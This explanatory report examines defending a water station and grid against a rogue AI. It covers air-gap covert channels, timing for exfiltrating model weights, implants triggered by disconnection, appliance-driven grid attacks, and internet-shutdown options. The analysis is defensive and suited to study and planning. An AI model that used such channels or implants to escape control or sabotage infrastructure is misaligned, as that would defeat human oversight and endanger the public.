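Sun and colleagues reached a maximum distance of 87.5 metres in one test and a maximum speed of 21,600 bits per second in another. The two may not be achievable together.

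Sun and colleagues made a video cable emit signals that ordinary LoRa receivers accept, even with the monitor turned off. LoRa is a long-range radio system for devices such as environmental sensors. Earlier radio channels usually needed special equipment close to the target, but companies have installed LoRa receivers around the world. Some belong to third parties and would pass the message on over the internet. If its software was already inside the station, a rogue AI might then get data out without sending anybody there.

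In Guri's smartwatch experiment, a computer sends data by sound to a watch that an employee wears into the building. The attacker has to infect both devices, and the wearer's body can block the sound. With a laptop as the transmitter, the watch received 5 bits per second without errors at every distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, it lost the whole message at 8 metres but received it perfectly at 9. The error rates are roughly multiples of one in 24, which suggests that the test messages were very short, so the exact range is uncertain.

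Choi and colleagues published a slower method in October 2026. Their software, which needs administrator rights, switches a USB device on and off or changes its power setting. A phone charging from the computer shows the changes, and so can a light on a mouse. At 0.2 bits per second, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take nearly 11 minutes. The phone's charging symbol may visibly change and the computer may display notifications, so the attacker would probably wait until the room was empty.

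Few experiments send data into an isolated system. BitWhisper does, and Guri also describes aIR-Jumper, which exchanges data in both directions using the infrared lights of security cameras. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* tested a network-controlled lamp as the transmitter. When the lamp moved only between levels 52 and 58 on its dimming scale, a camera read 97.9 per cent of the bits correctly, though the message was only the word "hi". Such a lamp in the control room could signal to an isolated computer with a camera, but only if planted software was analysing the camera's images.

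### What could such a channel carry?

An AI model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes, or 800 billion bits. Sending it at 1,000 bits per second would take about 25 years. At TEMPEST-LoRa's highest speed, it would take about 14 months of continuous transmission. BitJabber could send it in a month if a receiver stayed within 3 metres and nobody switched off the computer.

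A short trigger could be sent even over a slow channel. A 100-bit message takes a tenth of a second at 1,000 bits per second. Seven of those bits could choose between 128 actions that the attacker had prepared in advance, and the other 93 could form a code that random noise would almost never match. Sending the same message with BitWhisper would take at least twelve and a half hours, but that delay would matter little to an implant that had already waited a year.

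New instructions fall between these extremes. A replacement PLC program of 100 kilobytes would take about 80 minutes to send at MOSQUITO's highest speed, and more than 11 years by heat. The sound channel would work only if the receiving computer had suitable speakers or headphones, which PLCs rarely have, so software planted on the control server would have to receive the program and load it into the PLC.

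These channels could therefore give a rogue AI some control over an implant already in place. Stuxnet's makers could not stop the copies inside Natanz, but an AI with an inward channel might be able to stop an implant or choose when it acts. An implant could use an outward channel to report that it was ready or that the tank was low. But timers can stop pumps at many stations on the same night without any channel, so the extra control may not be worth the effort.

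Human spies have had little reason to use these methods, because a USB drive carries much more data. An AI might find them more useful, since it can't carry a drive itself but might already control an employee's phone or a nearby camera. It still couldn't use the channels in the table to plant the first piece of software, or to move a large model across the gap in a reasonable time.

### No confirmed attack

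No publicly confirmed attack appears to have used one of these channels to cross an air gap. ESET found no such case among the 17 sets of tools it compared. Guri's survey mentions real break-ins to isolated networks, including Agent.btz, which infected a classified US military network through a USB drive. The US Department of Defense responded by banning removable flash drives from its computers.

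The best-known claim of a real case is BadBIOS. In October 2013, the security researcher Dragoș Ruiu reported malicious software that infected the basic start-up program of computers running several different operating systems. He said that infected machines could communicate across an air gap by ultrasound, using their speakers and microphones. Another expert analysed each reported ability and considered them plausible. But people who examined the data Ruiu released from the affected machines found nothing abnormal, and nobody has since proved that BadBIOS existed.

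A few weeks after Ruiu's report, the press covered a laboratory prototype that sent data between computers using inaudible sound, over about 20 metres. The prototype showed that one of the abilities Ruiu described was possible, but it was not evidence that his computers had been infected. Similarly, a strange noise or temperature reading at a waterworks is not by itself evidence that its computers are infected. But a working covert channel would be hard to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that intelligence agencies have never used one.

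### Blocking the signals

The cheapest defence is to keep possible receivers away from the control server. Banning phones and watches within 10 metres would make the heat, magnetic and smartwatch channels much harder to use. A camera could still see an indicator light through the window, and a LoRa receiver could still pick up a signal from across the street. The town can block the camera's view of the lights by covering them or turning the server away from the window.

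The station can also buy computers without speakers, microphones or wireless cards, or remove these parts from the computers it has. Guri calls removing sound equipment "audio-gapping" and considers it highly effective, although planted software can still make some noise with fans and disk drives. Banning phone charging from the station's computers would block one version of the SPECTER attack, and logging changes to USB power could reveal the others.

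Metal shielding weakens radio signals, but magnetic signals such as MAGNETO's can pass through it. A filter on the mains supply lets ordinary current through but weakens faster fluctuations that might carry data. Shielding and filters both cost more than a rule about phones. The town would probably gain more by spending the money on checking updates and replacement parts, because every channel in the table needs planted software to work.

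Detection is less reliable. Guri warns that monitors for unusual signals raise many false alarms because ordinary equipment also emits sound and radio noise. A program on the computer can look for suspicious behaviour, but an implant with enough privileges can bypass it.

### How connected appliances could disturb the grid

An isolated station may still run on mains electricity, take its water from a shared pipe and buy chemicals on a shared market. An attacker who controls enough networked machines could disrupt any of these without sending the station a command.

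Generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most other places. If customers suddenly draw more power than the generators supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then increase the power going into the generators, but this takes a few seconds. If the frequency falls too far in the meantime, protective relays disconnect some generators to save them from damage, leaving the rest with even more demand to meet.

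If demand suddenly rises by a fraction x, the frequency f initially falls by about f × x / (2H) per second, where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the whole grid. With a frequency of 60 hertz and an H of 5 seconds, a 30 per cent rise lowers the frequency by 1.8 hertz per second, and a 1 per cent rise lowers it by only 0.06. Solar panels and many wind turbines add little or none of this stored energy, so the same attack does more harm when they supply much of the power.

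Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker switching on many hijacked internet-connected appliances at once. In a small model of the western US grid, a 30 per cent rise in demand made every generator disconnect. To cause that rise, the attacker needed about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters.

These numbers are small because the model is small. At 1 kilowatt each, 90,000 air conditioners draw 90 megawatts, which is 30 per cent of the model's total demand of about 300 megawatts. Soltan and colleagues put peak winter demand for the whole United States at about 500 gigawatts, so a 30 per cent rise there would take 150 million air conditioners. They estimated that, if each smart thermostat ran two air conditioners, those across North America could control 35 gigawatts in 2018, or 7 per cent of the US peak.

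Electricity flows over a grid according to physical laws, and operators can't simply direct it away from a crowded line. When an overloaded line disconnects, the power it carried moves to other lines, which may then fail too. The second simulation, which modelled the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, needed a much smaller rise in demand. An increase of 1 per cent led to 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of demand. Switching on about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5 per cent of Poland's households, would produce that increase.

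Huang, Cardenas and Baldick challenged these results in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), arguing that the earlier simulations had left out important protections. When the frequency falls, a real grid automatically disconnects selected groups of customers, sparing hospitals, before the generators have to shut down. Overloaded lines also take time to disconnect, and the delay varies from line to line.

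Huang and colleagues included these protections in a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The attacks from the earlier paper did not black out the modelled grid, so the researchers tried stronger ones, including repeated rises and falls in demand. An attacker using more than 8 million air conditioners could split the grid into separate islands or force controlled power cuts. The researchers concluded that blacking out the whole grid, or even a large part of it, would be very difficult.

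The second study is the better guide to a large grid with working protection, but it covers only one region. An attacker might also time the switching for greater effect. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes an attacker who measures the grid's frequency with a cheap sensor in any power socket and switches appliances in response, so that each change adds to the effect of the last. Soltan and colleagues found that an attack could also disrupt a black start, the process of restarting a grid after a blackout.

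*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says hacked thermostats could do worse damage by switching on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. It gives no simulation or source for this. The two grid simulations deal mainly with generators and lines that disconnect, which crews can usually reconnect much sooner than they could replace a transformer.

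An AI might be able to disturb the grid with computing equipment instead of household appliances. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) mentions earlier research on how remotely activated processors, screens and printers could affect the frequency of the European grid. Data centres are much larger loads. An AI that controlled a 500-megawatt data centre could change demand by the same amount as 500,000 air conditioners. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single large component, so one data centre probably couldn't cause a blackout, but several used together might.

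### Shared pipes and markets

Water systems can have a similar problem. Suppose 2,000 gardens in the town have internet-connected sprinklers that each use 20 litres a minute. If an attacker turned them all on, the sprinklers would use 40,000 litres a minute and could empty a 5-million-litre tank in about two hours, even with the station's controls working correctly. A valve that limits the flow to each district would slow the loss. If the treatment works upstream is still online, an attacker could also send the station badly treated water, so the station needs its own water-quality sensors.

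Market effects can do harm without breaking any equipment. In Soltan and colleagues' simulations, a 5 per cent rise in demand at peak times raised the cost of generating electricity by 20 per cent, because operators had to use more expensive reserve generators. An AI could also order large quantities of chlorine through ordinary-looking companies and leave the town's supplier with none. An air gap prevents neither problem, and a stock of chlorine at the treatment works helps only with the chlorine shortage.

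### Protection that acts locally

The best defence against sudden changes in demand is protection that needs no network. A relay in a substation can measure the frequency on its own wires and disconnect a group of customers when the frequency falls below a set level. It doesn't need a message from a control centre, which an attacker could block or forge. The reassuring results from Huang and colleagues depend on the relays working as designed. If an AI could change the relays' settings over a network, it might make them act too late or disconnect customers for no reason. Power companies therefore have good reason to isolate the relays even where they can't isolate the whole grid.

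Appliance makers can help by adding a random delay that remote commands cannot remove. If 90,000 air conditioners each wait a random time of up to 10 minutes before starting, about 150 start each second instead of all 90,000 at once. The total demand still rises, so the delay is better at protecting the grid's frequency than at preventing overloaded lines, but it gives operators time to start more generators.

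At the pumping station, a local relay can disconnect the motors from the grid when the voltage or frequency goes outside safe limits, and a backup generator can then take over. Huang and colleagues expect a black start of a large grid to take several days, so the station needs fuel on site for at least that long.

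## Should systems stay disconnected, or be ready to disconnect?

The town could keep its pumping station off every network all year, or leave it connected and disconnect it when danger threatens. A permanent air gap needs no warning. Disconnecting on warning lets the town keep remote support, quick updates and live data until then, but it fails if nobody notices the danger in time or if the station can't run on its own.

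Staff at a permanently air-gapped station also test its ability to run alone every day, because they have no other way to work. A connected station can lose that ability without anyone noticing. For example, it might pass an isolation test in March, and then in June a contractor might move the login server to a data centre to save money. The station would keep working until someone disconnected it. Matthew Rogers, an industrial-control specialist at CISA, warned operators in September 2026 that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

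But permanent isolation is harder to work under than a few weeks of isolation. Engineers who can never connect carry more USB drives across the gap, and someone may eventually install a modem to avoid driving in at night.

### Is there time to disconnect?

Disconnecting on warning stops an attack only if staff can detect it, decide what to do and pull the plugs before it does damage. Suppose an alarm sounds at the station 10 minutes after a break-in. The engineer on call needs 20 minutes to investigate and another 30 to reach a manager who can authorise the cut, and the night operator takes five minutes to pull the plugs. The station is then disconnected 65 minutes after the break-in. An AI as fast as the one that needed about 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory would have had access to the pumps for about 49 minutes.

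GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on AISI's hardest simulated network would leave operators plenty of time to disconnect, but only if an alarm sounded near the start. Being able to disconnect quickly would help little if nobody noticed the intruder for a week.

The town can save 30 minutes by letting the night operator disconnect without asking anyone. A device that cuts the links automatically could remove nearly all the delay, but it would cause more false alarms. The town could also disconnect when it hears that attackers have hit a neighbouring town. That works against an attacker who moves from one waterworks to the next, but if an AI struck a thousand at once, none of them would get this warning.

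The choice depends heavily on warning time, as an invented example shows. Suppose the town has a 4 per cent chance each year of a network attack that would cost it $5 million, an average loss of $200,000 a year. A permanent air gap costs $150,000 a year and prevents all of these attacks, for a net gain of $50,000. Being ready to disconnect costs $40,000 a year. If the staff disconnect in time for half the attacks, they save $100,000, for a slightly better net gain of $60,000. If attacks are faster and the staff disconnect in time for only one in ten, they save $20,000 and the town loses $20,000 a year overall, while the air gap still gains it $50,000.

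### Intruders who arrive before the warning

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that has broken into infrastructure companies in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. US agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and collected information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The agencies believe the group is preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future conflict.

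Volt Typhoon mostly uses stolen logins and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers. Disconnecting a system would shut out an intruder who was controlling it remotely, because a stolen login can't be used remotely without a connection. But it wouldn't remove anything the intruder had left running. For example, an intruder could use the same tools that engineers use to schedule backups to schedule a command that stops the pumps.

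An implant can use disconnection as its trigger. It might try to reach an outside server every hour and act after 72 failures in a row. A 24-hour isolation drill would not set it off, but in a real isolation it would stop the pumps on the fourth day, when outside help would be hardest to get. The town could run longer drills, and should have staff beside the pumps whenever it disconnects.

A permanent air gap doesn't keep out every implant either, since an implant can arrive on a drive or in a spare part. But if the intruders in Littleton had been targeting the control systems, an air gap would have denied them 300 days of exploring those systems. Without that access, an attacker is more likely to make mistakes when preparing an implant.

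### What governments ask of operators

CISA launched its version of CI Fortify on 5 May 2026, modelled on the Australian advice of the previous October. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the US plan assumes that in a conflict the telephone, internet and suppliers will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network. CISA therefore wants operators to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months", and to replace equipment or switch to manual running if isolation fails. It has begun assessing how well some operators could do this. Its regional offices, which carry out much of that work, have lost many staff, though the government has approved 329 new hires across the agency.

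Australia's target is for companies to be able to operate while disconnected for three months. Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate told iTnews that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but would have to plan properly for three months. If the crisis then lasted six months, the company would have had time to work out how to continue. The directorate is not a regulator, so it can't make anyone comply.

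Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that an electricity company short of capacity can choose to supply one customer over another, but water systems don't work that way. If the town's station can pump only 4 million litres a day in isolation, the hospital shares that water with every house on the same pipe. The town would have to close valves, ask residents to use less or bring the hospital's water by truck.

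For the fictitious transmission company, the Australian Signals Directorate sets out five stages. The last column below gives the likely loss at each stage.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What it probably loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control systems | Engineers have to travel to a site to fix faults |
| 2 | Remote access from computers on its own premises | Staff have to work at machines inside the control network |
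| 3 | All links between the control systems and other systems | Planning, billing and maintenance software gets no live readings |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other companies' control systems | Staff exchange some data with neighbouring grids by telephone |
| 5 | Every remaining outside link | The independent system operator's instructions arrive by telephone too |

The company has to decide in advance what will trigger each stage. It might start stage 1 when a serious flaw appears in its remote-login software, and stage 3 when it finds an intruder in the office network. It might start stage 5 when a substation receives a command that nobody in the control room sent. The directorate wants the company to be able to reach total isolation, and Hutchison calls this "probably the last measure of resilience".

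Disconnecting in stages limits the disruption from early precautions, so the company can take them on weak evidence. This suits a threat that grows over days or weeks, such as an approaching war. But staff need permission to go straight to stage 5 when an attack could reach the control systems in 16 minutes.

Some people in the industry think disconnection gets too much attention. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen logins well before a crisis response begins, so isolation alone "is not enough". He recommends controls inside the network, which his company sells. He is right, but CISA also assumes that attackers are already inside, so it pairs isolation with recovery. Process Online's *Critical industries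 need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore* objects, more practically, that operators can't isolate equipment they don't know about and can't work out in the middle of an incident what is vital.

### Did anyone plan for a rogue AI?

Governments wrote these plans with hostile states and criminals in mind. In the United States, the main fear is that China might sabotage infrastructure to keep the country out of a war over Taiwan. The July 2026 isolation guidance does not mention AI, and Hutchison raised it only as a tool for attackers. CISA's strategic plan of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

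Much of the preparation would work just as well against a rogue AI, since the operator needs the same spare parts, local login server and labelled plugs. The assumption that attackers are already inside is also sensible for an AI, but two others may not hold.

A war usually follows weeks of political tension, which gives operators time to move through the stages, but a rogue AI might give no warning. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to follow messages from CISA and the federal agency responsible for their sector. Those agencies would need some way to learn that an AI had escaped human control. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

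Wars also end, and a government can usually tell when the enemy has stopped fighting. After an AI incident, nobody may know whether a copy of the AI is still running somewhere. A station that had planned for three months of disconnection might have to choose between reconnecting too early and staying disconnected indefinitely.

### What running isolated costs

The station loses its remote engineers, the pump manufacturer's fault diagnosis and any software that runs in an outside data centre. Outside security analysts can no longer see its network unless it has an outward data diode. People also have to do the work that used to happen automatically between the station and other systems. If the station normally sends 20 readings an hour to the billing office and the treatment works, and each takes a minute to read out and write down, someone spends a third of every shift on the telephone.

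Isolated computers also miss software updates. This does little harm while the station is disconnected, because most network attackers can't reach the unpatched flaws. It becomes dangerous when the station reconnects. After three months, it may lack three monthly rounds of fixes for flaws that attackers have had time to study. The engineer therefore has to install the updates from clean media before anyone reconnects it.

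An electricity company has a harder time because a grid needs constant coordination. Many electricity markets recalculate how much each power station should generate every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Operators can't relay that many instructions to dozens of power stations by telephone, so they would probably fix a schedule for several hours at a time and keep extra generators running to cover the errors, which burns more fuel. The company also has to know which parts of its grid could run as islands, each supplied by its own local generators. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense, writing in POWER, says companies need engineering analysis and operator training to work this out.

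Staff are probably the largest expense. A transmission company that could no longer control its 80 substations remotely would need someone at each of them day and night, which takes about five employees per substation, or 400 in total. If the company can keep the substations and the control centre connected over its own fibres, it avoids nearly all of this staffing. Hutchison acknowledges that operators will have to invest, and says her agency published the guidance in time for them to include the spending in their multi-year budgets. Neither she nor the guidance gives a cost estimate.

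These drawbacks differ so much between systems that most operators should isolate some permanently and prepare to disconnect others. A safety controller or a protective relay already works alone and seldom needs a change, so permanent isolation has few drawbacks. The same is true of the controls at the town's pumping station, if an outward diode carries the readings. The control centre of a large grid gains too much from its connections to give them up all year, so preparing to disconnect it makes more sense.

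### Three companies that had to manage without

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. They had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, and they also damaged the devices that the control rooms used to command the substations. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, but the control rooms were still not fully working more than two months later. According to iTnews, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls this "analogue resilience", but the engineers were improvising without a rehearsed plan. Restoring power by hand worked because the substations still had manual controls and the companies still had people who could use them.

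In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The company cut its plants off from the network, refused to pay and ran much of its production by hand. Its power stations ran normally. The division that shapes aluminium into finished parts depended more on computers, and its output fell to about half for the first few days before recovering to 70 or 80 per cent of normal in most of its plants. Norsk Hydro estimated its losses at 300 to 350 million kroner in the first week and 550 to 650 million kroner (about $65 to $75 million) over the first half of the year.

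Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US east coast, shut down its whole 8,850-kilometre pipeline in May 2021 after ransomware infected its office computers. The shutdown was a precaution, and there was no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. The pipeline stood idle for about five days, and the Australian Signals Directorate says the fuel shortages lasted a week. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because the company had not planned properly for restarting the pipeline by hand. The regulator said this had contributed to the shortages.

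Colonial could not run in isolation, so disconnecting stopped the service it was meant to protect. Norsk Hydro lost a great deal of money but kept making aluminium. Neither company, nor the Ukrainian distributors, faced the conditions that the three-month target assumes. The rest of the economy was working, so they could telephone suppliers, order parts and bring in outside experts. A town whose chlorine supplier was also offline would find it much harder to run its waterworks by hand.

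### Disconnection as a response to loss of control

Operators aren't the only ones who might pull the plugs. A government could order networks or power stations to shut down in order to stop an AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes by how much damage they would do:

- **Class 0** affects no more than a single site. A developer might shut down one data centre.
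- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by cutting off cloud regions, parts of the internet or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down vital infrastructure such as power and factories in an emergency, and could harm billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care.

The town would hardly notice a Class 0 response. A Class 1 response might cut off its internet and telephone service, which is close to what CI Fortify prepares it for. A Class 2 response would also cut off mains electricity, so the station would run only until its generator ran out of fuel.

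Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI that fights back from an accident in which several AI systems drive one another out of control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Against a hostile AI, which would wait for such a reset, he recommends steps that officials authorise one by one and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

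A breaker that fails should leave the link disconnected. At the pumping station, a relay could work like the pump's hard-wired trip, keeping the data link connected only while a monitoring device sent a steady signal. If the device detected an intruder, crashed or lost power, the signal would stop and the relay would disconnect the link. The relay must not cut power to the pumps, or every crash of the monitoring device would also cut off the water.

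Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. He makes an exception for cases where an AI has already damaged people's ability to respond, and would then set the thresholds very high. His Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can find and control, but an AI spread across household computers might survive the closure of every large data centre.

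The people who would have to give such orders seem to want preparation more than new powers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted resilient infrastructure and a response plan in place before a crisis like this.

### Could anyone switch off the internet?

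*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) notes that there is no single plug to pull on a powerful AI, because such systems run across many machines. One alternative is to cut the connections between the machines. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could use any of three methods to shut down the global internet alone and at short notice.

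One option uses the messages that networks send each other to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Facebook accidentally cut itself off this way in 2021. But for this to work, the US government would have to control nearly all of the largest providers, most of which are probably based abroad.

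Another targets the internet's name-lookup system. The system's top level consists of 13 root servers, copied to nearly 2,000 places and run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Shutting them down would have little effect at first, because other computers keep copies of recent answers. After about a day, most lookups would fail. People would struggle to use the internet without names, but an AI could store the network addresses and carry on.

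The remaining option is to disconnect cables. More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables carry internet traffic, so nobody could cut them all in time. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is reliable. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt it down without using the internet themselves. Without preparation, the shutdown would also do severe economic harm and disrupt the control systems of vital services. Preparing those services to run in isolation would reduce this harm, even if they normally stayed connected.

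Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres, so his pessimism doesn't apply to them. The town can unplug its own pumping station in five minutes without any foreign government's agreement.

He also considered exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse would destroy the AI's electronics. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to strongly affect an area the size of the contiguous United States, the results would be uncertain, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. An air gap would not protect the town from the pulse, which could destroy the grid that powers the pumps and perhaps the PLCs as well.

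### False alarms

Serious attacks are rare, so most alarms will usually be false even when the monitoring is good. Suppose the station faces one attack every ten years, its monitoring detects 90 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten years, the staff can expect 0.9 genuine alarms and about 3.7 false ones, so any given alarm has only about a 20 per cent chance of being genuine.

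Disconnecting is still worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine, multiplied by the harm that disconnecting would prevent, is greater than the cost. If a day in isolation costs the town $20,000 and disconnecting in time would prevent $5 million of damage, the operator should disconnect even when the alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. The expected benefit is $50,000 at 1 per cent and $1 million at 20 per cent.

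The same calculation is much less favourable for an internet shutdown. If a shutdown did $500 billion of damage and the alarm had a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, the shutdown would have to prevent more than $2.5 trillion of harm to be worth ordering. Gruetzemacher suggests acting when the damage from an incident exceeds roughly what the containment would cause. That is reasonable once officials are sure what they are facing, but if the alarm is doubtful, they should act only when the threat is much larger.

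False alarms can also make staff slower to disconnect. Staff who have disconnected four times for nothing may take an hour to investigate the fifth alarm. An attacker can exploit this by setting off alarms until the operator turns them off or raises the threshold. An attacker who only wants disruption may not need to break into the controls if the company responds to an alarm by stopping its own service, as Colonial did.

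The best remedy is to make it easy to run the station in isolation, with local copies of every service it needs, trained staff and regular drills. The operator can then disconnect on a faint suspicion, and a false alarm means only a few hours of telephone calls for the town. If the station runs so well alone that nobody minds the interruption, the town should reconsider whether to keep it connected.
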